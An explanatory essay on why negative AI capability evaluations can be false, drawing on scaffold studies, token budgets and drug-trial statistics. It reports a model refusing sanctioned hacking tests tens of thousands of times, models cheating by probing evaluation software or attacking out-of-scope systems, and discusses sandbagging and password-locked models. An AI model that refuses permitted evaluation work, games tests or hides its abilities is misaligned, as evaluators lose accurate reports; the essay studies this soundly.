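In programming, the scaffold may affect token use more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A token budget that is ample for one scaffold could be far too small for another.

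*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a broader comparison of five models and three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and reading files. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, one made the model write a complete plan before acting, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding runs that a software fault had ruined.

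| Model | Gap on easier tasks | Gap on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, that was true on the easier tasks but not on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with all three scaffolds. The gaps of 4 and 6 points between its best and worst scores probably overstate any real difference, because noise would produce a gap even if the scaffolds were equally good.

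The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 probably overstates the effect of the scaffold alone. It falls to 14 points if the ruined runs count as failures. The ReAct loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus 4.7 about equally, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace had also switched off reasoning in all five models, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

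These results fit AISI's description of current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer across models and tasks. An evaluator can't assume that a scaffold that worked well for the last model will work well for the next, or that a new scaffold will improve much on a good one.

### A skill that 20 people failed to elicit

Sometimes a model has a skill that nobody manages to bring out. In April 2026 a blogger learning Ancient Greek described a textbook exercise that Claude Opus 4.6 kept getting wrong. The model filled in the blanks with suitable words but got some accents wrong, which in Greek can change with the neighbouring words. It seemed to know the rules, because it got the accents right when it translated an English version of the passage back into Greek. The blogger challenged readers to get a correct answer without knowing any Greek, and later offered a $100 prize.

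Just over 20 people sent in attempts, and none of those using Opus 4.6 succeeded. Typically they told the model to look for mistakes, or had it produce many answers and pick the best. On average these methods seemed to do worse than asking once. Opus 4.6 almost never listed accents among the things to check, and picking the best answer doesn't help when every answer contains the same error.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after the challenge began. The blogger tried it with reasoning accidentally left off, saw it fail and assumed the challenge was still open. With reasoning on, Opus 4.7 solved the exercise on the first attempt.

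It isn't clear what improved. The blogger suggested that Opus 4.7 might divide Greek text into more convenient tokens, but another person found that the two models split the Greek words in sample passages in basically the same way. The new model may just be better at this kind of problem.

This was a single exercise, and the blogger picked it because the skill was hard to bring out. Even so, 20 failed attempts were little better evidence than a handful would have been, because people who didn't know that accents were the problem tended to try the same few things. Evaluators face the same difficulty when they test a model in a field where they can't recognise a correct answer.

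### Old models and conclusions about "AI"

Academic researchers often test models that are well behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to sort 112,303 papers and identified 18,574 that tested named language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. Where they could, they compared the best model in each paper with the best model available at the time of the test, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

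The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Of 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 were counted as testing nothing better than GPT-3.5. However, many of these named their model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor assumed meant an old version.

The size of the gap is quite uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points, and with no delay it rose to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be rated, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may also choose models more carefully, so the figure for all papers could be higher.

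About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the models tested. A paper may correctly report that GPT-4o mini can't diagnose a disease, but its abstract is misleading if it says that AI can't. Similarly, the result of the failed gefitinib trial was accurate for the patients enrolled but misleading for patients with the right mutation.

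Papers also leave out details that readers need to judge a negative result. Gringras and Salahshoor checked the full text of 524 papers on models that could reason at length, and only 21% reported whether reasoning was on. Readers of the other 79% can't tell whether the researchers made the same mistake as the blogger with Opus 4.7.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a newer model or better tools. Contrary to their expectation, they did not find that papers with negative conclusions had used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. After adjustment for field and year, the negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the best model, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away.

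That is some evidence against the idea that outdated models explain most negative conclusions, but it isn't strong, because researchers with better models may have set them harder tasks or judged them by higher standards.

To illustrate how several weaknesses could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor took Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and calculated that it might fall to 9.9% after nine changes, such as removing the model's tools. Six of the nine steps are rough estimates, and each of the three measured steps also replaced the model with an older one, so the 9.9% doesn't measure how much a poor method alone would lower the score.

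### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) claimed to have found a basic limit on what reasoning models can do. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

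Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved easy versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Around that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

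Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests for the failures that Apple's researchers reported. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers included such puzzles and counted them as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move. At about 10 tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take around 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000-token limit. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded.

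The point about River Crossing is right, because failing to solve an impossible puzzle isn't evidence of a weakness. But impossible puzzles don't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen's case on the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. The models began to fail at 8 disks, which takes 255 moves or roughly 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that models were choosing to stop early, citing one model's statement that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. The test in which models wrote programs involved only a few trials. It also didn't measure whether models could carry out the moves reliably, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and a model could write the program from memory.

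In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so the model never had to write a long answer. It still struggled with about 8 disks or more. Two copies taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

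River Crossing turned out very differently. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of moves work. They ran each version ten times. Because they used a different model, their successes can't show what the models Apple tested would have done.

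Apple's researchers seem to have been right that these models made real mistakes in long sequences of moves, but those mistakes don't show that the models had reached a fundamental limit. As with agents on long tasks, a small, steady error rate can look like a sudden collapse. A model that made mistakes on 1% of moves would solve the 5-disk puzzle in 73% of attempts but the 8-disk puzzle in only 8%. A steady error rate can't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to make its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

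Apple also gave the models no way to run a program, though most people would now have an AI system use one to solve a puzzle with thousands of moves. All the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so neither side's results provide much evidence about what current models can do.

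## Checks that tell an absent effect from an inadequate test

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a short note for medical researchers, objects to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant benefit, because the word suggests that there is none. How much a failure should count against an effect depends on how likely the test was to detect the effect if it was real. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a drug works or that an AI model has a capability, and the test never produces false positives. A failure should lower that chance to 9% if the test detects real effects 90% of the time, but only to 41% if it detects them 30% of the time.

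### Checks in drug trials

One good check is to give some patients an active comparator, a drug already known to work. If they improve more than the placebo group, the trial was able to detect a benefit of that size. The FDA calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns that if a trial lacks this ability, finding that a new drug matches an old one does not show that the new drug works, because both may have done nothing.

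Merck tested aprepitant as a treatment for depression. The drug blocks the NK1 receptor, which responds to a chemical messenger called substance P. *Lack of Efficacy of the Substance P (Neurokinin1 Receptor) Antagonist Aprepitant* (Keller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2006) reports that an early trial looked promising. In a later dose-finding trial, neither aprepitant nor the established antidepressant fluoxetine did better than placebo. That result was little evidence against aprepitant, because the trial also failed to detect the effect of a drug that works.

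One of the Phase III trials gives much stronger evidence that aprepitant has no effect on depression. *Aprepitant gegen Depression unwirksam* (Oberpichler-Schwenk, 2005) reports that patients on paroxetine, an established antidepressant, improved by 2.9 points more than those on placebo. Patients on aprepitant improved by only 0.1 points more than placebo at 160 mg and 0.4 points more at 80 mg. The drug had probably reached its target. *The Significance of NK1 Receptor Ligands and Their Application* describes brain scans of healthy volunteers in which aprepitant occupied more than 90% of the NK1 receptors in one brain region after two weeks at over 100 mg a day.

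None of these checks would have been enough alone. Paroxetine's success shows that the trial could detect a benefit of about 3 points, but not that Merck had chosen the right dose of aprepitant. Two doses that differ only twofold can both be too low. The scans make that less likely, but they came from healthy people and can't show whether blocking the receptor helps depression.

Even with all three checks, some researchers still blame the dose. Rupniak and Kramer (2017), in *NK1 receptor antagonists for depression*, cite five randomised trials in which drugs of this class relieved depression, and suggest that the doses chosen from the scans were too low. *Experimental medication treatment approaches for depression* mentions a related argument, that such drugs must occupy nearly 100% of the receptors to work. In the simplest model of binding, going from 90% to 99% occupancy takes 11 times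 the concentration, so the aprepitant trials may not have tested near-complete occupancy. The trials are strong evidence against aprepitant at the doses used, but weaker evidence against blocking the receptor completely.

### A curve that has flattened

AI evaluators have a rough counterpart to each of these checks. Where a drug trial tests several doses, they can plot capability against tokens used and check that the curve has flattened by the token cap.

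A flat curve is some evidence that the model has reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test can cause the flattening. A cap on turns or running time may end every run before it reaches the token cap. An average over many tasks can also hide a few on which the model was still improving. The curve applies only to the rules used in the test. On HealthBench, scores stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens, yet the share of successful runs was 14 points higher after several submissions than after the first. An evaluator who allowed only one submission would probably have seen an equally flat curve at a lower level.

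Evaluators can also check how failed runs ended. When models received feedback on whether their answers were correct, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. But running out of tokens doesn't prove the budget was too small. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report of a joint testing exercise, describes a model that regularly hit its token limit on a set of hacking tasks. Much larger budgets hardly improved its success rate, apparently because it used the extra tokens without making progress.

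### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is working on a standard for the "minimum informative budget", which is how large a budget must be before a failure is good evidence that the model can't do the task. The idea is to raise the budget until the model's reach stops growing. McFadyen and colleagues define reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Suppose a model's reach is 30 of 100 tasks with 2 million tokens, 44 with 10 million, and 51 with both 30 million and 100 million. The minimum informative budget for that model, scaffold and set of tasks would be about 30 million tokens, and failures at 10 million would be weak evidence of inability.

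This method doesn't work for a model that solves nothing. Its reach is zero at every budget, so evaluators can't tell whether it lacks the ability or still has far too few tokens. The length of the task gives a rough guide to how many tokens it needs. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If a model has made no progress on a week-long task after 50 million tokens, too small a budget is a likely explanation. However, the estimate comes only from hacking and software tasks, and it varies a lot between tasks.

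A minimum token budget can also go out of date. A more efficient model might complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with fewer than the 30 million tokens needed so far. AISI is trying to forecast performance at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. If that works, evaluators could estimate the minimum without doing the longest runs each time.

### Reading the transcripts

A score can't show whether the model tried. In a study published in October 2025, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts, the full logs of what agents wrote and what their tools returned, from nine models that each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool about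 60,000 times across its 710 attempts.

The effect of these refusals depends on how they were spread across tasks. If the model refused about equally often on every task, each task still got around seven real attempts. If it refused every time on some tasks, it never tried about 21 of the 71. The second seems closer to the truth, because in a sample of ten tasks that no model had solved, this model ran hardly any commands on seven. AISI couldn't say how many more tasks the model would have solved without the refusals, but thought its score might have been much higher.

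The transcripts also showed that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. Three others often declared a task unsolvable or asked a nonexistent user for help, which AISI thought better prompts might reduce.

AISI used another language model to search some of the transcripts for particular statements. Searching 90 of them for one statement cost about £30, so searching all 6,390 could cost around £2,000 per statement. The search covered one message at a time and left out the models' hidden reasoning. Even a careful human reader would miss some false negatives, since a model that needed one more hint, or one that failed on purpose, may leave a transcript that looks like one from a model that lacks the ability.

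### Tasks known to be solvable

Evaluators can guard against impossible tasks, like some of the River Crossing puzzles in Apple's paper, by having a person solve each task in the same environment. A solution by another model is even more useful, because it shows that the task can also be solved with the given scaffold, grader and token budget.

On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview served in effect as an active comparator for Sonnet 4.5. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack from start to finish. Sonnet 4.5 had the same budget of 100 million tokens, but its progress levelled off early. Since the attack could be completed within that budget, Sonnet 4.5's failure is fairly good evidence of a real limit in its capability.

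It isn't conclusive, because a different scaffold might have suited Sonnet 4.5 better. Evaluators also can't assume that a newer model should pass whatever an older one passed, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. There may be no model known to have the most dangerous capabilities. In that case, human experts can show that a task is possible, but not how many tokens a model would need.

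### What repeated runs can prove

If a model fails every time in n independent runs, evaluators can calculate how high its true success rate might still be. A model that succeeds with probability p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of failing all n runs. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 30 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 as high as about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* traces the formula, which doctors know as the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Eypasch and colleagues recommended in 1995 that doctors report such upper bounds for complications that have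 not yet occurred. For example, a surgeon who has lost none of 30 patients can't rule out a death rate of nearly 10%.

The tests that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also allow for a few successes. A single success raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Their sequential version checks the tally as runs come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, so it uses up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent.

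An evaluation that tests several capabilities needs a correction, because each extra test is another chance to wrongly clear a model. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the upper bound on the success rate after n straight failures rises from about 3/n to 5.3/n, so ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 530 straight failures for each capability instead of 300.

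These bounds apply only to the set-up the evaluators used. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that a measured rate depends on the elicitation method and the scoring rule as well as on the model. It also depends on the tasks. Suppose the 300 failures came from 30 runs on each of ten tasks. If the model could do one in 20 tasks of that kind, there would be a 60% chance that it could do none of the ten, no matter how often the evaluators repeated them.

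A better elicitation method can provide far more evidence than extra runs. The same paper considers a hypothetical method that elicits harmful output 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one. If one attempt with this method elicits no harmful output, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results on a benchmark where the dangerous model produces harm once in 1,000 attempts and the acceptable one once in 2,000.

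### Stopping early

Developers often stop a trial when its conditional power is too low. Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumed benefit for the remaining patients. Suppose the invented drug from earlier is tested at 25 mg in 200 patients and compared with placebo in another 200. The final difference must be at least 3.92 points to be significant. Halfway through, the drug is ahead by only 1.0 point, so the second half of the trial must show a difference of 2 × 3.92 − 1.0, or about 6.8 points. The standard error for half the trial is 2.8 points. If the true benefit is 1.0 point, as the data so far suggest, the probability of a difference that large in the second half is about 2%.

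Stopping is sensible, because the conditional power is only 11% even when calculated with the drug's true benefit at 25 mg, which is 3.3 points. But a new trial of the same drug at 100 mg would have a 91.5% chance of success. The 2% applies only to the regimen tested, since no patient in the stopped trial took 100 mg. Roche's decision to stop the first gantenerumab trial for futility likewise applied only to the doses tested, 105 mg and 225 mg.

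AISI's optstop tool ends AI tests early, though by a different rule. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), it stops when the estimated success rate is precise enough, by default when a 97% credible interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop when further runs no longer narrow the interval. In nine trials, each with about 2,000 planned runs, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

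Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the evaluators are looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five, so the actual interval must shrink to less than 1 percentage point before testing can stop. With no successes, a simple Bayesian calculation suggests that this takes about 415 runs, compared with 80 without the multiplier. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 runs would still have a 12% chance of failing all 415. None of the nine trials had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately.

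Like a futility rule, optstop applies only to the method in use, so stopping work on one prompt or scaffold isn't evidence that an untried one would fail. An evaluator using Meta's original hacking test might reasonably have given up on GPT-4 Turbo, which later got a perfect score with Naptime's tools.

### Models with a hidden ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model whose ability they already know. They train the model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the ability without the password. In one set of experiments, fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few worked examples, or writing the first words of its answer, worked fairly well. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, was not effective.

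If a method recovers the hidden ability in 90% of models that researchers deliberately built to underperform, that is some reason to trust it when it finds nothing in an ordinary model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that the result may not carry over, because an ordinary model might underperform through a different mechanism. Testing several kinds of hidden ability would help, but researchers can only hide an ability they already know how to bring out, so these tests can't cover skills nobody has managed to elicit. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on the tests themselves.

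### When elicitation limits what a model could do

Redwood Research separates what people could get out of a model from what the model might do on its own. To assess misuse, evaluators can compare the testers with the attackers they stand in for. If 100 full-time contractors fail to get dangerous help from a model, a lone terrorist with fewer skills probably will too. This conclusion holds only until elicitation methods improve, so the developer must repeat the test periodically. The developer must also keep control of the model, because no team of testers can stand in for everyone who might work on a model that anyone can download.

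Barnett and Thiergart reach a similar view. They think a company may be able to justify assuming that its tests elicit enough of a model's capabilities to assess misuse risk, if testers can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They don't see how a company could currently justify that assumption for the risk of a model acting on its own, because testers would have to elicit nearly everything the model can do.

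A model acting on its own might do better in real use than it did in the test, for example because it deliberately underperformed in the test, which researchers call sandbagging. A company that relies on prompts to bring out a model's capabilities would have to show that sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can think of the strategy, whether its scores fit the trend of earlier models, and whether it fails tasks that look easy for it. When Redwood wrote, models seemed barely capable of that kind of deception, but this part of the argument becomes weaker as models improve.

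The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This should remove sandbagging if the model also sandbags on the training tasks, scores worse there as a result, and stops sandbagging in response to the training.

Any of these conditions can fail. A company might have ten dangerous tasks, train on five and test on the other five. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with another AI, and that task is in the test half, training won't correct the sandbagging. The scores may also be a poor guide, because human graders can't always recognise the best answer. Training a model to imitate people can make it worse. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to copy the humans might lose a strategy that suits it. A model that avoids its best strategy during training will never earn a reward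 for it, although people can sometimes counter this by telling the model what to try.

Redwood expects fine-tuning to remove simple sandbagging quite easily, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model could learn from few examples. The argument is strongest when the training tasks are many and varied, graders can recognise good work, and the same method has recovered hidden abilities in other models. Redwood says that how well elicitation works is ultimately "a messy empirical question".

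Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect if the company leaves a large enough safety margin. AISI similarly argues that the case for a model lacking a dangerous ability becomes less convincing as the model's results approach the danger threshold. If the threshold is solving 80% of a set of tasks, a model that solves 5% can probably be judged safe even if better elicitation would double or triple its score. But a modest improvement in the prompt could push a model that solves 70% over the threshold.

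## Estimating how many negative AI results are false

Nobody has measured what fraction of negative AI results are false. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how many of the tested models had the ability and how often the tests were good enough to reveal it. Neither number is known for AI tests, and both probably differ from those in drug trials.

### Adding adequacy to the formula

In a large set of tests, each of one model on one task, let π be the fraction in which the model has the ability being tested. Let a be the probability that a test was adequate, meaning that its token budget, tools, prompt and grading gave the model a fair chance to show the ability. Let w be the power of an adequate test, which is the probability that it detects an ability the model has. If inadequate tests never detect anything, a test detects a real ability with probability s = a · w.

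Suppose also that there are no false positives. The negative results then consist of the abilities that the tests missed, π(1 − s), and the true absences, 1 − π. The false-negative share is

F = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + 1 − π].

The inputs in the table are illustrative, not measured. The π of 0.25 is the share of working drugs that Burt and colleagues assumed in their simulation.

| π | a | w | Missed per 100 tests | Negative results per 100 tests | F |
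|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 11 | 86 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 26 | 66 | 40% |

Making 30% of the tests inadequate doubles the share of negative results that are false. Raising π from 0.25 to 0.6 then triples that share, although the tests are no worse. If 60% of the models had the ability, applying the 13% from a drug record to equally good AI tests would therefore give only a third of the true share.

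The odds that a negative result is false are π/(1 − π) multiplied by 1 − s, the probability of missing a real ability. Raising π from 0.25 to 0.6 raises π/(1 − π) from 1/3 to 3/2, which multiplies the odds by 4.5 if s stays the same. F can never exceed π, and it reaches π only if the tests detect nothing.

The formula makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that inadequate tests never detect an ability. If they detected a fifth of real abilities, the 40% would fall to 36%. Second, it uses the same a for all tests, though a should describe only tests of models that have the ability. A model that can barely do a task probably needs more tokens and better prompts than one that can do it easily, so a may be lowest for abilities that have only just appeared.

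### How common the ability is

Most drug candidates don't work, and that changes slowly. The abilities of AI models change much faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the share of public tasks leading models passed in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

If the benchmark detected 90% of real abilities throughout, π rose from 26% to 89% and F rose from 3% to 45%. F rose because fewer of the tested abilities were truly absent, even though the benchmark's detection rate stayed the same. This example ignores faults in the tasks, which are common, but it shows how quickly an estimate of F can go out of date.

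Evaluators push π back down by writing harder tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical life cycle in which models first score below 50% on a benchmark, and it falls out of use once they reach 90 to 95%. F is therefore likely to be low for a new, hard benchmark and high for an old one. A test of whether a model can replace a leading weapons specialist presumably has a lower π than a test of everyday programming, so F could differ greatly between them even with equally good elicitation.

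### How the tests themselves differ

AI tests are cheap to repeat. An average run in AISI's hacking tests cost about $10, whereas Burt and colleagues assumed that a drug's Phase II studies cost $40 million and its Phase III studies $163 million. An evaluator can therefore try several budgets and prompts, which raises both a and w and so lowers F. But most academic papers test only one set-up.

Outsiders also can't repeat an AI test once a company withdraws the model and keeps its weights private. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked the 15 models it named and found that ten were no longer available to query by 17 August 2026. A drug company, by contrast, can make the same molecule again decades later, as the revival of xanomeline shows.

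A single success means much more in AI than in medicine. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, so a drug trial has to compare averages. A model that really breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, so an evaluator can run the test many times and count even one success as a positive result. If a model succeeds in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one success. Repeating the test therefore raises w and lowers F. The advantage shrinks when an answer could be a lucky guess. Requiring two successes, as McFadyen and colleagues do when they measure which tasks a model can solve, cuts the chance of a positive result from 65% to 26%.

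The success also has to be genuine. Drug trials are designed to keep false positives to a known rate, usually 5%, but AI tests have no such guarantee. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in hacking tests at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

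Leaked answers cause false positives even when the model doesn't cheat during the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. On one task, the model reasoned from its memory of release notes for a later version of the software. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied solutions from the software projects' stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

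False positives in the original tests raise F slightly, because they remove some true negatives from the negative results. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the 40% in the table would become 42%. False positives in a retest distort the estimate more. Suppose 13 of 100 negative results are false, the retest detects 90% of those, and models pass by cheating in 10% of the other cases. Researchers would see about 20 apparent reversals, nearly nine of them spurious.

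Fine-tuning can have the same effect, because further training may teach an ability instead of revealing one. If researchers count every success after fine-tuning as a reversal, they will overestimate F. They could check for this by giving the same training to a weaker model that almost certainly lacks the ability. If that model also passes, the training probably taught the ability. Raising a drug's dose doesn't create this problem, because the molecule stays the same.

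Finally, a model may underperform deliberately, which a drug can't do. This lowers a and raises F. If a tenth of the capable models in the 40% example hid their ability, the share would rise to about 43%. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because a model that hides an ability once may hide it every time. Outside evaluators also struggle to rule out deliberate underperformance on their own. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, including one that the model was not especially prone to hiding its capabilities.

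### Failures contain more than their share of faulty tests

An obvious way to estimate a is to examine tasks that models failed and count how many were faulty. OpenAI did this with 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the automatic grading rejected correct solutions because it required unspecified details, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, it checked for features missing from the task description.

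We can't conclude that a is about 0.4 for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked these tasks after a model had trouble with them, and faulty tasks are more likely to cause trouble. In the 40% example, 30% of all tests are inadequate, but they produce 45% of the negative results, because many of the adequate tests produced positive results.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. People have relabelled the set's 50,000 images twice, and about 11% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 image classifiers in one comparison got wrong, 61% of the original labels were wrong. Only 11% of those images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is the kind of hard image a benchmark designer would hope to find. Image classifiers are much simpler than AI agents,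 but the same thing should happen in any benchmark with some faulty tasks.

Researchers can still use an audit of failures if they change the formula. Let q be the fraction of negative results that came from inadequate tests. An inadequate test that never detects anything provides no information, so the ability is still present in a fraction π of those cases. For the other cases, the original formula applies with a = 1:

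F = qπ + (1 − q) · π(1 − w) / (1 − πw).

With q at 59.4% and w at 0.8, F is 17% if π is 0.25 and 45% if π is 0.6. So even a careful expert audit leaves a wide range for F unless researchers also know how often the model had the ability. These figures assume that the model is as likely to have the ability needed for a faulty task as for a sound one. o3 also solved some of the 138 tasks in some of its runs, so not all 138 were negative results.

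Vendrow and colleagues found that faults in the questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of model failures on most of the 15 older benchmarks they examined. This doesn't mean that half of the failures hid a real ability, because a wrong answer to a question that makes no sense isn't evidence either way. A failure is a clear false negative when the model gave the right answer and the answer key was wrong. On the 14 benchmarks without images, the researchers removed 310 questions as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to only 26.

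They also found that many failures were real. For example, most of the models they tested in January 2025 failed a simple question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". These models said "it" referred to the pen instead of the coffee.

### What existing AI data can supply

Data on larger token budgets come closest to directly measuring how many negative results are false. McFadyen and colleagues reported how many runs eventually succeeded when models received feedback on their answers, and what share of those successes came only after the usual budget. These figures are enough to calculate what fraction of the runs that failed at the usual budget succeeded by the higher cap.

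| Benchmark | Runs that had failed at the usual budget | Of those, succeeded by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 47% | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 66% | 23% |
| TerminalBench | 35% | 3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 32% | 1% |

On the top two benchmarks, about a quarter of the failures at the usual budget would have become successes if the run had continued. These are percentages of runs, and a model that failed one run may have solved the same task in another, in which case nobody would have concluded that it lacked the ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, some of the later successes may have been guesses, since a model that is told its answer is wrong can try another.

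The 1% for SWE-Bench Pro may reflect the tasks more than the models. About 31% of the runs never succeeded, and OpenAI has since estimated that roughly 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Extra tokens can't help a model pass a task whose grading rejects correct work. But the two percentages are similar partly by coincidence, because some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass and the best models now score about 80%.

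None of these percentages is a general estimate of F. Adding tokens reverses only failures caused by too few tokens, not those caused by poor prompts or missing tools. The tasks were also far from a random sample of those in published research. McFadyen and colleagues chose difficult benchmarks with established scoring methods and tested recent models from two leading companies. Many academic studies test older models on medical, legal or educational tasks, often without tools.

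Other well-known reversals have the same problem. A better agent overturned at least 86% of GPT-4o's failures on a set of hacking puzzles, and a new prompt changed the outcome on 17 of 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In both cases, researchers retested because they expected an improvement, much as drug companies retest their most promising failures. An average of 1%, 25% and 86% would therefore depend mostly on which benchmarks people reran.

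### Arguments for and against the comparison

The drug record is useful to AI evaluators mainly because drug developers have already faced the same problem of inference. They retested only the failures that looked promising, so they never learned how many of the other negative results were false, a mistake AI evaluators could still avoid.

But that doesn't justify applying percentages from drug trials to AI, because the formula for F applies equally well to smoke detectors and pregnancy tests. Anyone who does so has to show that π, a and w are similar in the two fields, and the evidence on π alone suggests they aren't.

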